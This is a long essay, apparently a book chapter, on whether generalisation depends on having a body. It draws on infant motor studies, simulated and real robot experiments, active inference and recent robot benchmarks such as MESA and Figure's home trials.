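Adolph explains these results by proposing that each posture is a separate balancing problem. A sitting infant sways around the hips and a crawling infant around the wrists, with different muscles and a different view of the ground. The same gap is therefore a different situation to the infant in each posture. The results count against the idea that infants learn a general fact, such as that heights are dangerous or that bodies need a floor.

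Infants may have judged gaps better when sitting because they had more practice at it, or because gaps are harder to judge when crawling. An earlier study by Adolph helps to separate these explanations. She followed infants on slopes of up to 36 degrees as they learned to crawl and then to walk. By their last weeks of crawling, they slid down or avoided slopes that were too steep. In their first weeks of walking, they walked down the same slopes, even just after refusing them on hands and knees, and they learned to judge slopes no faster than they had as crawlers. Crawling was the more practised posture in this study, and infants judged slopes well in it. The Society for Research in Child Development describes a similar result with adjustable drop-offs. Experienced crawlers refused the large ones, while new walkers stepped off even a 90 cm drop.

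Within one posture, though, the infants generalised well. Their judgements kept improving even as their bodies grew and their skills changed, so that a slope that was risky one week could be safe the next. A comparison group that had not practised on the laboratory slopes did about as well, and none of the infants had met slopes elsewhere. Ordinary time spent crawling or walking on flat, safe ground helped them improve. Adolph (2008), in *Learning to Move*, describes this as learning to learn: infants learn to work out what their bodies can do at the moment, and they can apply this skill to surfaces they have never met.

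This account is more specific than Dreyfus's. The infant's body shaped which situations the infant treated as alike, as Dreyfus said it would. But a human body was not enough to produce the right generalisation, and it also blocked a transfer that an adult would think obvious.

### Reaching for where the toy used to be

Another well-known mistake by infants shows that the order of experience can affect behavior. In the A-not-B task, which the psychologist Jean Piaget made famous, an infant faces a box with two covered wells, A and B. *Habituation and Dishabituation in Motor Behavior* describes the usual procedure. The infant watches an experimenter hide a toy at A, waits a few seconds, and reaches for it. After six rounds, the experimenter hides the toy at B in full view. Infants of about seven to ten months typically reach for A again, while older infants reach for B.

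Piaget took the error as evidence that young infants don't yet understand that objects exist independently of their own actions. In 2001, Esther Thelen and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the infant's history of movement. Each reach to A leaves a trace that makes another reach in that direction more likely. Seeing the toy go into B creates a competing pull toward B, which fades while the infant waits.

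To illustrate the competition with invented numbers, suppose each reach to A adds 0.1 to the pull towards A, and seeing the toy at B creates a pull of 1 that halves every second. After six reaches, the pull towards A is 0.6. If the infant can reach immediately, the pull towards B is still 1, so the infant reaches for B. After a three-second delay, the pull towards B is only 0.125, so the infant reaches for A. With just one earlier reach to A, the infant would still reach for B after the delay, because the pull towards A would be only 0.1. The actual model uses a continuous range of reaching directions that support or suppress one another. In the model, older infants succeed because they can keep the cue to B active through the delay.

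The timing of the error favours this explanation. *Mindful movement and skilled attention* points out that infants make the mistake only after a delay of a few seconds, which is hard to explain if they have the wrong concept of an object. Posture matters too. Linda Smith, Thelen and colleagues reported in 1999 that infants who sat for the A trials and stood for the B trial were much less likely to make the error. Standing changed the feel of the reach and the infants' view of the box, but gave them no new information about where the toy was.

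Psychologists also use the error to study planning and self-control, and *Action‐selection perseveration in young children* treats it as a case in which earlier choices temporarily override current information. Whether the error is described in terms of movement or choice, six successes at A make the B trial look to the infant like a seventh A trial. This fits Dreyfus's claim that order and frequency affect generalisation, and shows that they can make it worse. But a simulated agent with a memory also has a history of its own actions, so such a history doesn't require a human body.

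### A first-person view in a simulated room

Simulation lets researchers change one feature of an agent's situation and keep the rest fixed, which they can't do with infants. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network by reinforcement learning to follow short instructions such as "find a toothbrush". In one test, the agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. It then lifted the others on instruction almost perfectly, without further training.

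To see what this depended on, they set the same task in two simulated worlds. The agent learned to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed. The test was whether it could put the other seven there. In one world, the agent moved through a three-dimensional room and saw it in the first person. In the other, it moved on a 9-by-9 grid and saw the whole grid from above. A third version kept the grid but showed only the 5-by-5 area around the agent, so the picture scrolled as it moved.

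| What the agent saw | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with the other seven objects |
|---|---|---|
| The whole grid, from a fixed point above | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Part of the grid, centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| A three-dimensional room, in the first person | 0.99 | 0.63 |

Centring the view on the agent accounted for most of the difference between the two worlds. Accuracy was still 0.64 when Hill and colleagues enlarged the centred view to take in the whole room, so the benefit did not come mainly from the agent seeing less and having to remember more. They attribute it to the agent always appearing at the same place in the image. A bed immediately to the agent's left always appears in the same position in the centred view, but it can appear in 72 different positions on the grid in the fixed view. The centred view therefore has a symmetry built into it, much like a policy that receives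 only the distance and direction from gripper to lemon.

Moving around also helped the agent. Hill and colleagues trained a nearly identical network to choose between two objects in a single still image, given an instruction such as "find a red ball". On new combinations of colour and shape, this network was right 80% of the time, while the agent, which could approach the objects and see them from many angles, was right every time.

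Other improvements came from training on more objects, not from the agent's viewpoint. In a test of negation, the agent had to find the object that was "not a box". After training on negated instructions for six objects, it was right 40% of the time with new objects, which is worse than guessing. Training on 40 objects raised its accuracy to 60%, and training on 100 raised it to 78%.

This early result came from small simulated worlds, with five training runs for each version of the task. Hill and colleagues offered no theory of why the effect occurs. Later work on robot arms is consistent with it. In *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands*, Hsu, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that a camera on the robot's hand led to better generalisation than an outside camera, both in simulation and on a real arm. The advantage held only if the hand camera's view showed enough to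 do the task. When it didn't, the robot also needed the outside view, and adding that view made generalisation worse.

These experiments partly support Dreyfus, because an agent can find some similarities more easily when it sees the world from its own position and has a front and a back. But the agent on the scrolling grid was a white square with no limbs or human shape, and a programmer gave it the helpful viewpoint by moving the picture.

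### Networks that learned from human data

The main objection to Dreyfus is that networks without bodies now generalise in many of the ways that people do, which suggests he overestimated the odds against it. Language models learn mostly from text, yet they can suggest which objects in a kitchen would serve as a hammer. The vision-language model that controlled a robot arm in *VLMs are Native Action Models* had no training on robot actions. *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) found that some general-purpose vision models already divide objects into meaningful parts, and that some contain information about how people interact with those parts. These models identified usable parts about as well as methods that learn from examples of people handling objects.

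A defender of Dreyfus can reply that the networks learned what to treat as similar from human bodies, though indirectly. Photographers usually hold the camera upright, near eye height, and point it at things that matter to people. Writers mention the handle of a mug far more often than its underside. Human bodies therefore influence what the training data contain and how often. People who rate a model's answers during training also supply a human standard of success. Developers usually shuffle the data, which removes most of the order of human experience, so order may matter less than Dreyfus supposed.

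Robotics researchers use these traces of the body deliberately. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, describes work that extracts affordances from videos of people moving, often without labels. *VLAff* (2026) detects hands and the objects they touch in first-person videos, reconstructs the hands in 3D, and then paints the person out of the image. The model learns to predict from the edited image where to make contact, how to grasp and what path to follow.

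A defender who gives this reply can still hold that human similarities come from human bodies, but must drop the claim that a learner needs a body of its own. The reply could also explain too much, since a defender could credit any success to traces of the body in the data. To be testable, it has to predict which similarities a learner can't pick up second-hand. These probably include similarities that depend on information people rarely write down or photograph, such as where their own limbs are from moment to moment.

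*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of such a weakness. It had existing vision-language models direct a simulated human body. At each step, the model chose a basic skill, and a separate controller turned the choice into less than a second of full-body movement, with realistic gravity and collisions. The controller handled balance, so failures reflected the model's choices rather than clumsy execution. The models failed to tell where the body was, whether it had reached its goal, or whether it had hit an obstacle. The defender would predict this, but it doesn't show that only learning through a body would help. Training on records of bodies in motion might also work, as might a program that reports the body's position.

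The other reply is to accept that Dreyfus's account was too strong. His concession about chess already allowed that a being without a body could learn some skills, and networks trained on human data have since learned many more. This leaves a narrower claim about skills in which the right similarities depend on the agent's own body. For example, leg length affects whether an agent can climb a step, and a crawling infant cannot rely on what it learned while sitting.

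For these skills, the similarities people notice can mislead a robot. A robot trained on videos of people could learn to group a mug with a jug because both have handles. If it lifts things with a suction cup, it would do better to group the mug's smooth side with a plate and a window pane. This is one reason moving a policy from one robot body to another is difficult. Dreyfus, in *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, allowed that a network with its own sense of similarity might have "an alien sort of intelligence", but thought it would fail to find its way about in our world. A robot with a suction cup, however, needs some similarities that people don't use in order to clear a table.

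## Using action and feedback in place of extrapolation

A robot with a suction cup can lift an unfamiliar mug without knowing in advance where to grip it. It can press the suction cup against one side, measure whether the seal holds, and try another spot if air leaks in. A wrong first guess does little harm if the robot can detect the mistake and has time to try again. Moving can also help an agent avoid mistakes, because it changes what the sensors receive and sometimes turns a confusing input into one that is easy to interpret.

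### Regularities that raw input hides

In *Trading Spaces* (1997), Andy Clark and Chris Thornton explained why some patterns are so hard to learn from raw input. In what they called a type-1 problem, the regularities are visible in the data as they stand. In a type-2 problem, they appear only after the learner transforms the data. Pfeifer and Scheier (1998), in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*, reproduce their example, in which a learner receives two numbers and must answer 0 or 1:

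| First number | Second number | Size of the difference | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first number alone doesn't help predict the answer, because each of its values appears equally often with both answers. The second alone helps only a little. But the answer is 1 exactly when the two numbers differ by 1. A learner that uses the difference can also answer for 8 and 7, although both are far outside the table. Dividing step height by leg length had the same effect in Warren's experiment.

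Clark and Thornton suggested that a learner could recode a problem internally, using what it already knows to filter new input. They also speculated that a learner might recode a problem by acting on the world, but knew of no definite case. In *Of ants and academics*, Oberlander (1997) replied that such cases are common, because people often recode a problem by building an external representation of it, such as a diagram or a written sum.

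### Robots that move to tell objects apart

The roboticist Stefano Nolfi found in 1996 that a robot standing still can have great difficulty telling a wall from a small cylinder, though the distinction looks easy. He placed a wheeled robot about 5 cm across in front of each object, at 180 orientations and 20 distances, and recorded the readings from its infrared sensors, which detect nearby surfaces by reflected light. He then trained neural networks to tell the two objects apart from a single set of readings. Pfeifer and Scheier report that the simplest networks classified 22% of the patterns correctly, and networks with an extra layer 35%. Guessing between two objects would be right half the time, so the scoring was probably stricter than a simple two-way choice. Many of the readings were ambiguous because a wall and a cylinder can produce much the same signal.

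Nolfi then let the robot move and used artificial evolution to find a controller. He started with 100 random networks. In each generation, he kept the 20 that spent the most time near the cylinder and made five copies of each with random changes. After 100 generations, the robots avoided walls and stayed near the cylinder, rocking back and forth and from side to side.

In *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System*, Nolfi describes the robots' behaviour with four rules. The robot turns left if its right sensors detect something, turns right if its left sensors do, backs away if its front sensors do, and otherwise drives forward. None of the rules refers to walls or cylinders. Near a cylinder, a left turn changes the readings so that a right turn follows, and the robot stays where it is. Near a wall, a left turn leads to readings that trigger another left turn, until the robot has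 turned away. The robot therefore behaves correctly towards each object without first identifying it. It still has to turn by the right amount, because small differences accumulate and can keep it from settling beside the cylinder.

Pfeifer and Scheier used the same kind of robot, with a gripper, to measure how movement changes the input. Their arena held 15 cylinders 1.5 cm wide and 15 cylinders 4 cm wide. The robot had to carry the small ones to a home base and learn to leave the large ones alone. The experiment worked as follows:

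1. The robot drives around until it comes near an object. Each of its eight infrared sensors has about 1,000 possible values, so there are about 10²⁴ possible combinations. As the robot approaches, the readings for small and large cylinders overlap.
2. Three simple processes run all the time. One drives the robot forward, one turns it away from obstacles, and one turns it slightly towards anything at its side. Together they make it circle the object.
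3. While the robot circles, its sensor readings hardly change. Its two wheels run at different speeds, and the difference between them, which sets how fast the robot turns, is larger around a small cylinder.
4. The robot tries to pick the object up. If it succeeds, it strengthens the link between the preceding readings and movements. The large cylinders are too heavy to lift, so they never produce this signal.
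5. Over time, the robot stops trying to pick up large cylinders.

If the robot keeps a gap of 1 cm, its centre follows a circle with a radius of 4.25 cm around a small cylinder and 5.5 cm around a large one, so at the same speed it turns about 29% faster around the small one. The motion of its wheels therefore gives a measure of the object's size.

Pfeifer and Scheier also estimated how many independent dimensions were needed to account for the non-random variation in six of the sensors. Readings taken at random distances and angles needed four, readings during an approach needed two, and readings during circling needed one.

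Circling helps because it removes the variation that comes from the robot's position but keeps a quantity that depends on the object's size. Fewer dimensions alone aren't an advantage, since a broken sensor that always gave the same value would also vary very little. The robot can start from an angle it has never met and still end up in the same circling motion. A new kind of object is harder to handle. A box, for example, would make the turning rate jump at every corner, and the robot couldn't work out what to do with it from its experience with cylinders. Pfeifer and Scheier also chose the circling themselves, so the robot didn't have to discover a useful movement. They only speculate that movement can sometimes turn a type-2 problem into a type-1 problem.

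Pfeifer and Scheier also describe a simulation by Randall Beer in which an agent that could move left or right had to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The agent evolved to move until the object was straight above it, scan the object by moving from side to side, and only then stay or move away. Its own movement brought each object to a standard position, whereas in the grid world of Hill and colleagues a programmer centred the picture on the agent.

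### The broken traffic light

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) applies this idea to AI in general. It draws on enactivism, a tradition in cognitive science that treats perception as something an agent does. On this view, to perceive is to know how one's movements change one's sensations, for example that turning the eyes left shifts the scene to the right. The paper also cites the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly larger than any agent and so will always appear to be changing. If this is right, no fixed set of training data can be enough, and an agent has to keep checking its expectations against what happens.

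Their main example builds on one in *LLMs don't know anything*, a 2024 letter by Goddu, Noë and Thompson. Someone sees coloured lights on a wall repeat in the order green, yellow, red. They can predict that green follows red without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the colours, or what would change the sequence. Goddu and colleagues argue that no amount of such observation could give anyone the idea of making something happen.

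Rafiee and Sutton then suppose that the traffic light gets stuck. A video-generating model that has learned the usual sequence can continue it, but generating the next colour doesn't help anyone. An enactive system could trigger the crossing signal, stop the traffic or look for the fault. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that the two systems differ in kind, and that the video model has no other way to respond when the pattern breaks. They consider reinforcement learning the existing method closest to the enactive account because the agent gathers its own data, but they say it lacks other parts of that account, such as standards of success that come from the agent's own needs.

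The example shows why predicting the next observation is not enough for choosing an action. The work on recovering world models supports this, since records that contain few kinds of action can leave the effects of other actions undetermined. But videos and texts include many broken traffic lights and what people did about them, and a system that learned from these could respond sensibly to its first one, so "nothing to fall back on" is too strong. The ability to act also helps only if the agent knows which actions are safe tests, and driving into the junction to find out whether the cross traffic will stop is unsafe.

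A passively trained model can also be part of a system that acts, like the vision-language model that controlled a robot arm using new images at each step. Its ability to respond to unexpected events depended partly on this feedback loop, not only on its training.

### Active inference and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's active inference framework describes perception and action with the same mathematics. An agent constantly predicts its sensations, and it can reduce a mismatch by changing the prediction to fit the input, which is perception, or by changing the input to fit the prediction, which is action. Suppose the lemon robot closes its gripper and predicts pressure on both fingers, but detects it only on the left one. It can infer that the lemon is further left than it estimated, or move its hand left until both fingers press on the lemon.

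The theory measures the mismatch as surprise:

surprise = −log₂ p(s | m)

Here p(s | m) is the probability of the sensation s under the agent's model m. An event with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits. Surprise is usually too hard to compute exactly, so in the theory agents minimise free energy instead, which they can compute and which is never smaller than the surprise.

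The "dark-room problem" is the question of why living things, if they try to avoid surprise, don't find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. Thornton, Friston and Clark debated it in a dialogue published in 2012. Friston answered that surprise depends on the model as well as the input. If an animal's model gives darkness a probability of one eighth at any moment, the animal's surprise is 3 bits for each moment in the room. If a cave animal's model gives darkness a probability of seven eighths, its surprise is only about 0.2 bits per moment, so only the first animal has a reason to leave, even though the room is equally monotonous for both.

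Thornton worried that this answer makes the theory true by definition, because one can always credit an animal with a model under which its behaviour is unsurprising. Friston accepted that the statement is a tautology and compared it to natural selection, in which the fit survive and survivors count as fit. Clark found the framework valuable but pointed out that it fits so many ways of life that it may explain little about any particular mind.

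Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the objection, noting that people dance, ride rollercoasters and read poetry, and sometimes seek surprise for its own sake. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied in *Controlled Optimism* that agents tend to predict good outcomes. As Sun and Firestone summarize the reply in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, an agent that predicts a full belly will register hunger as an error, which it can remove by eating.

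In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues reply instead that an agent that leaves the room may make worse predictions for a while, but what it learns will improve later ones. When they extend free energy to future sequences of actions, the formula includes a term that favors actions likely to bring information. They concede that this may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They also say that the free-energy principle is a framework that can't be tested directly, although particular models built on it make testable predictions, for example about eye movements.

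For an agent in a new situation, the reply from Seth and colleagues is more useful because it gives the agent a reason to investigate unfamiliar things before they cause trouble. But it doesn't ensure that the agent will respond well to what it finds. An agent used to ordinary tweezers predicts that squeezing will close the tips. If it squeezes a pair with crossed arms and the tips open, it could revise the prediction or squeeze harder to try to make it come true. In active inference, the choice depends on the precision of the prediction, which is roughly the agent's confidence in it. Van de Cruys and colleagues note that predictions, like habits, often gain precision through repetition. Years of practice with ordinary tweezers could therefore delay the correction.

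### How people adapt to strange forces

In 1994, Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi studied how people adapt when a familiar movement stops working. Volunteers held the handle of a robot arm and reached for targets 10 cm away, taking about half a second each time. Then the robot's motors began to push on the hand with a force that depended on how fast and in which direction it was moving:

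force = B × velocity

B is a fixed table of four numbers that converts the two components of velocity into the two components of force. The force is zero when the hand is still, so people felt nothing unusual until they moved. At first, the force bent their normally straight reaches into hooks. After several hundred practice reaches, the paths were nearly straight again.

The most informative reaches came when the experimenters switched the force off without warning. The hand then veered off course in roughly the opposite direction to the original error. People must have learned to predict the force and push against it in advance, because removing it would not have had this effect if they had only stiffened their arms or corrected each reach as it went wrong. A half-second reach also leaves little time for corrections, since people take a tenth of a second or more to respond to what they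 see or feel.

The same researchers also found that people who had practised in one part of the workspace showed the same kind of after-effect in another part, where the arm had a different posture. This suggested that they had learned the force in terms of their joints rather than directions in the room. In 1996, Gandolfo, Mussa-Ivaldi and Bizzi had people practise in only a few directions and found that the after-effects were strong in nearby directions and weaker in more distant ones.

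To test extrapolation, Goodbody and Wolpert trained volunteers in 1998 to make one movement, of a single length and duration, against a force that depended on velocity. The volunteers then made movements that took half as long or went twice as far, reaching speeds at which they had never felt the force. The learning carried over substantially, and of the patterns the researchers tested, linear extrapolation described it best. ReLU networks also tend to extrapolate linearly, which works only if the true relation is linear, as it was in this experiment.

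How far the learning spreads also seems to depend on what people treat as the cause of the error. In 2008, JoAnn Kluzik and colleagues detached the handle from the robot while volunteers watched. The after-effect was then 40% as large as when the force disappeared without warning, which suggests that people had attributed much of the force to the robot. When the force had built up gradually during practice, the figure rose to 60%. This apparently led people to attribute more of the error to their own arms, so they carried more of the correction into movements without the robot.

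In these experiments, feedback corrected only the practised movements, and people still had to extrapolate those corrections to every other movement.

### Robots that adapt during use

Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Ashish Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets a four-legged robot adjust to the ground in a fraction of a second. A policy first learns to walk in a simulator, where friction, load and motor strength vary from one attempt to the next. Besides the robot's joint readings, the policy receives a short list of numbers, z, that summarises these conditions. The real robot can't measure them directly, so a second network learns to estimate z from the last half second of joint readings and actions. If a leg moves less than usual after the same command, for example, the robot is probably carrying more weight. On the real robot, the second network updates z about ten times a second,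 and the policy uses it to choose each movement.

Without further training, the real robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass with no failures in the reported trials, and walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70% of attempts. The simulator had contained no sinking ground, vegetation or stairs. Neither network changes during use. They were trained to recognise which of many simulated conditions the present one resembles, and sand presumably affects the legs much as some mixture of those conditions would. If so, the method identifies similar conditions from training instead of extrapolating, and it would still have trouble with a condition whose effects were unlike any in the simulator.

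*LocoFormer* (2025) extends a walking controller's memory from half a second to several attempts. After training on many randomly generated simulated robots, the controller adapted to added weight and failed motors. In extreme cases, it used its early falls to walk better on later attempts. A robot can use falls this way if it can fall safely.

Robot arms can also adapt without retraining. In *VLS*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy which can place a cup in the middle of a table but fails near the edge has the motor skill but has tied it too closely to the places where it learned it. Their method leaves the policy unchanged and steers it during use. A vision-language model identifies the relevant objects, divides the task into stages, and writes a short program for each stage that scores proposed movements, for instance by how close they bring the gripper to the cup. While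 the policy refines random noise into a movement, the method repeatedly nudges that movement towards a higher score. Feedback as the robot moves determines how strongly to steer and when to begin the next stage.

On CALVIN, a simulated test with long tasks, the method raised the success rate by up to 31 percentage points over earlier steering methods. On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the layout of objects and the wording of tasks, it improved existing vision-language-action models by up to 13%. The method depends on Liu and colleagues being right about why the policies fail. If a policy has never learned to keep squeezing a pair of tongs while the arm moves, steering can't supply that skill. A program that scores movements from camera images also can't account for a lemon being slippery if it looks like any other.

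Latent Policy Barrier, which Liu and colleagues describe among related work, uses a learned model to predict where a robot's current actions will lead, then adjusts them to keep the robot close to situations the expert visited. DAgger prepares a policy for its own mistakes during training, whereas this method corrects them during use. Liu and colleagues object that it relies on a predictive model that can be wrong and needs more computation while the robot is working. The method can help when the arm has drifted to the left of the demonstrated paths, because there is a familiar path to return to. It can't make a blue plate familiar if the demonstrations used white ones, because moving the arm doesn't change the plate's color.

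### Late feedback and costly tests

Feedback can make errors worse if it arrives late. Suppose the lemon robot's hand is 4 cm to the left of the lemon, and at each step it moves by the full error in its latest image. If the image is up to date, the hand reaches the lemon in one step. If the image is one step old, the hand still reaches the lemon, but the next image shows the old error, so the hand moves another 4 cm and overshoots. It then keeps swinging 4 cm to either side of the lemon. If the image is two steps old, the swings grow.

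If the robot corrects only half the error at each step, the hand settles in both cases, but even with up-to-date images it needs several steps instead of one. The robot can also keep track of the movements that the image doesn't show yet, but it then has to predict their effects, and in an unfamiliar situation that prediction is an extrapolation.

Adaptation also requires some conditions to stay stable long enough to learn from. When Scheidt, Dingwell and Mussa-Ivaldi (2001) randomly changed the strength of the force from one reach to the next, people adapted to roughly its average, which was wrong for most individual reaches. Windridge and Thill, in *Representational fluidity in embodied (artificial) cognition*, describe a related requirement for robots that map a room while working out their own position in it. Such a robot can be uncertain about both the map and its position, but it has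 to take for granted what its motor commands do. If "forward" and "turn left" swapped meanings at random, it could never settle on a map.

Some actions can't be undone. A robot that drops a glass gets clear feedback, but can use it only when handling the next glass. Even when an agent can try again, it may not learn from its last attempt. The infants in Adolph's experiment usually tried the same gap again immediately after falling into it.

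Exploration has drawbacks too, which an agent can weigh against the expected loss from a wrong guess. Suppose an unfamiliar fruit has a 20% chance of being soft, crushing a soft fruit with a firm grip counts as a loss of 10, and the time taken by a gentle test squeeze counts as a loss of 1. Gripping firmly without a test has an expected loss of 2, which is more than 1, so the test is worthwhile. If the chance of a soft fruit is only 5%, the expected loss is 0.5, and the robot does better to skip the test. Asking a person can sometimes provide the same information without touching the fruit. But the robot's estimates of how likely the fruit is to be soft and whether a gentle squeeze is harmless can only come from fruit it already knew.

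## How far robots generalise to new homes, objects, tasks and bodies

Developers now train robots on data from many kitchens, bedrooms and laboratories, so it is harder to say what is new to them than it was for the lemon robot, which was trained on fifty demonstrations. A robot may have folded towels in many homes but not in the one where it is tested, and a model may perform a task well but never have done it with a particular arm. Epoch AI, a research group, warns in a 2026 review that most demonstrations show robots fine-tuned on specific tasks in specific settings, and advises against assuming that a skill transfers unless someone has explicitly shown that it does.

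### Changing one thing at a time

In simulation, researchers can move an object or replace it and leave the rest of a task alone. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, built a benchmark on this principle for policies that follow written instructions. It has a one-armed robot, with 7,000 training demonstrations of 70 tasks, and a two-armed robot, with 6,833 demonstrations of 57 tasks. Most tasks involve picking something up and placing it, or moving a simple jointed object. After training on these demonstrations, a policy faces five suites of tests:

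- **Familiar tasks** repeat the training tasks, but with new layouts and new sets of surrounding objects.
- **New positions** move the objects that matter. For the one-armed robot, they lay on one half of the table in training and lie on the other half in the test, just like the lemon that moved from left to right. For the two-armed robot, the change affects which arm has to act or how the arms work together.
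- **New objects** belong to familiar kinds, such as a differently shaped mug.
- **New combinations** join familiar steps into tasks that the training set doesn't contain.
- **New categories** involve kinds of object that never appear in the training set.

The table gives success rates for two systems. π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, had the best average of the seven trained policies. GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI language model, had no training on the benchmark and moved the grippers by calling tools. It was run only on the two-armed tests.

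| Suite | π0.5, one arm | π0.5, two arms | GPT-6.1-Sol, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 62.8% | 68.7% | 41.2% |
| New positions | 68.6% | 70.5% | 41.8% |
| New objects | 55.4% | 48.1% | 43.9% |
| New combinations | 46.7% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| New categories | 26.4% | 18.6% | 52.4% |

If a scene offers only one thing to do, a robot can succeed without using the instruction at all. Every MESA scene therefore contains several plausible tasks, and Wilcox and colleagues record when a robot completes one that nobody asked for. Their language-following rate is

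L = S / (S + D)

where S is the share of trials in which the robot completes the requested task and D is the share in which it completes a different one. A robot that does the right task in 60 trials out of 100, a wrong one in 20 and nothing in the other 20 has a rate of 60/80, or 75%.

For π0.5 with one arm, the rate was 87.6% on familiar tasks, 81.5% on new combinations and 44.1% on new categories. Working backwards from these figures gives an estimate of how its trials ended:

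| Suite | Requested task | Different task | No task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 63% | 9% | 28% |
| New combinations | 47% | 11% | 43% |
| New categories | 26% | 33% | 40% |

New combinations mostly added trials in which the robot completed no task, while new categories added many in which it competently did the wrong one. By the same calculation, this second pattern is stronger with two arms, where about 46% of new-category trials ended in a different task and 19% in the requested one. Robots asked for something unfamiliar probably often go for a familiar object nearby. Wilcox and colleagues point out that the trials with no completed task are harder to interpret, because the robot may have misunderstood the instruction, moved clumsily, or both.

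The suites contain different tasks, so comparing their scores requires care. The one-armed position suite has only ten tasks, which may be easier than the average of the other seventy. That could explain why π0.5 did better with objects on the unfamiliar half of the table (68.6%) than on familiar tasks (62.8%), since moving an object surely doesn't help. When Wilcox and colleagues compared the same tasks with and without the change, policies generally did worse after it. π0.5 lost relatively little, while its predecessor π₀ and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 lost a lot. They report no such comparison for new combinations (46.7%) or new categories (26.4%), so harder tasks may explain part of the fall from 62.8%. Harder tasks are unlikely to explain all of it, since a harder movement wouldn't make a robot complete the wrong task almost four times as often.

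The same caution applies to GPT-6.1-Sol, which scored higher on new categories than on familiar tasks. The "familiar" tasks were no more familiar to this agent than the rest. Its success depended heavily on the kind of movement: within the familiar suite, it completed 64.1% of pick-and-place trials, but only 26.5% of trials where one arm hands an object to the other and 13.1% of trials with jointed objects. A suite with more picking and placing would therefore raise its average even if the objects were no easier to recognise. It also had ten attempts at each task, while the trained policies had fifty.

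Comparing two systems on the same suite is safer. With two arms, π0.5 led GPT-6.1-Sol by 27.5 percentage points on familiar tasks and trailed it by 33.8 on new categories. π0.5, which was trained on robot data, was better at moving, but the general model was better at identifying which object the instruction referred to. One possible explanation is that robot training damages what a vision-language model has already learned about objects. GR00T N1.6 keeps its vision-language part frozen during training, and with two arms it had the best score of the trained policies on new categories, at 26.1%. But with one arm it scored only 14.1%, well below π0.5, so freezing can't be the full explanation.

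π₀ and π0.5 almost always did better with more demonstrations of each training task, but adding a wider variety of tasks did little to help. Wilcox and colleagues doubled the one-armed training set with 736 extra tasks that used the same actions on different objects, and found no consistent improvement. π0.5's score on new categories went from 26.4% to 23.0%, a difference that could be chance. (The amount of training stayed the same, so each demonstration got less of it.) Earlier training mattered more than the number of demonstrations. With ten per task, π0.5 consistently beat π₀ with a hundred.

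Experiments by Physical Intelligence suggest which parts of π0.5's earlier training helped it generalise. The complete model followed 94% of instructions in tests outside its training distribution and 86% in familiar tests. Without web data, such as image captions and questions about pictures, the rate fell to 80% in the unfamiliar tests and stayed at 86% in the familiar ones. Without data from stationary robots in many other homes, the rate in the unfamiliar tests fell to 33%. Scores from different tests are hard to compare, since the complete model did better in the unfamiliar tests than in the familiar ones.

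MESA's results come from simulation, but its ranking of policies broadly agrees with that of RoboArena, where people compare real robots without knowing which policy controls each one.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In a real home, the layout, lighting, furniture and objects are all new at once. Figure, an American company that makes humanoid robots, rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2026 to test its Helix 2.5 model, and its founder, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of video of the robot at work. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules in detail. The robot had three jobs:

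- Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking at most a minute for each toy.
- Fold towels so that the four corners lie within an inch of each other, taking at most three minutes for each towel.
- Make a bed, with the cloth smooth and the pillows and both corners of the duvet in the top third.

A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole job, and as a failure if anyone intervened for safety. Figure used one fixed version of the model for each job and didn't adjust it between homes.

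Helix 2.5 succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model with the same architecture and task-specific data but no pretraining. *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, by Леви in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports 237 successes in 420 trials with pretraining and a success rate of 8.3% without it.

Counting only complete jobs lowers both rates and widens the gap between them. Suppose a robot has to put away 14 toys and has the same chance of success with each. If that chance is 96%, it finishes the job 56% of the time (0.96¹⁴), but if it is 84%, it finishes only 9% of the time. This is only an illustration, because Figure's percentages cover all three jobs, but it shows that a moderate improvement in each movement can make a long job much more likely to succeed.

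The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had trained it on each of the jobs with data from other places. An AI model and human reviewers then checked that none of the test objects appeared in those data. The pretraining used a separate collection called Index, which consists of videos of people doing everyday activities. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, every 1,000 hours of footage include 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments, and contributors upload 30 minutes of video every second.

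Infobae reports that no test job accounts for more than 1.90% of the pretraining data, which Figure gives as evidence that the result doesn't depend on one heavily represented task. But 1.9% is still a lot of video, about 820 hours from a single day at the reported rate of 43,200 hours a day. The model may have learned from many people making beds in many bedrooms, which is the kind of wide sampling that Hasson and colleagues recommend.

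The comparison shows that pretraining on Index helped greatly, but it doesn't show that videos of people are better than other pretraining data. The model that scored 9% started with random weights, while most recent policies, including Figure's own Helix 02, start with a pretrained vision-language model. Starting without pretraining is a severe handicap, and in MESA a diffusion policy without it averaged 1.1% across the one-armed suites.

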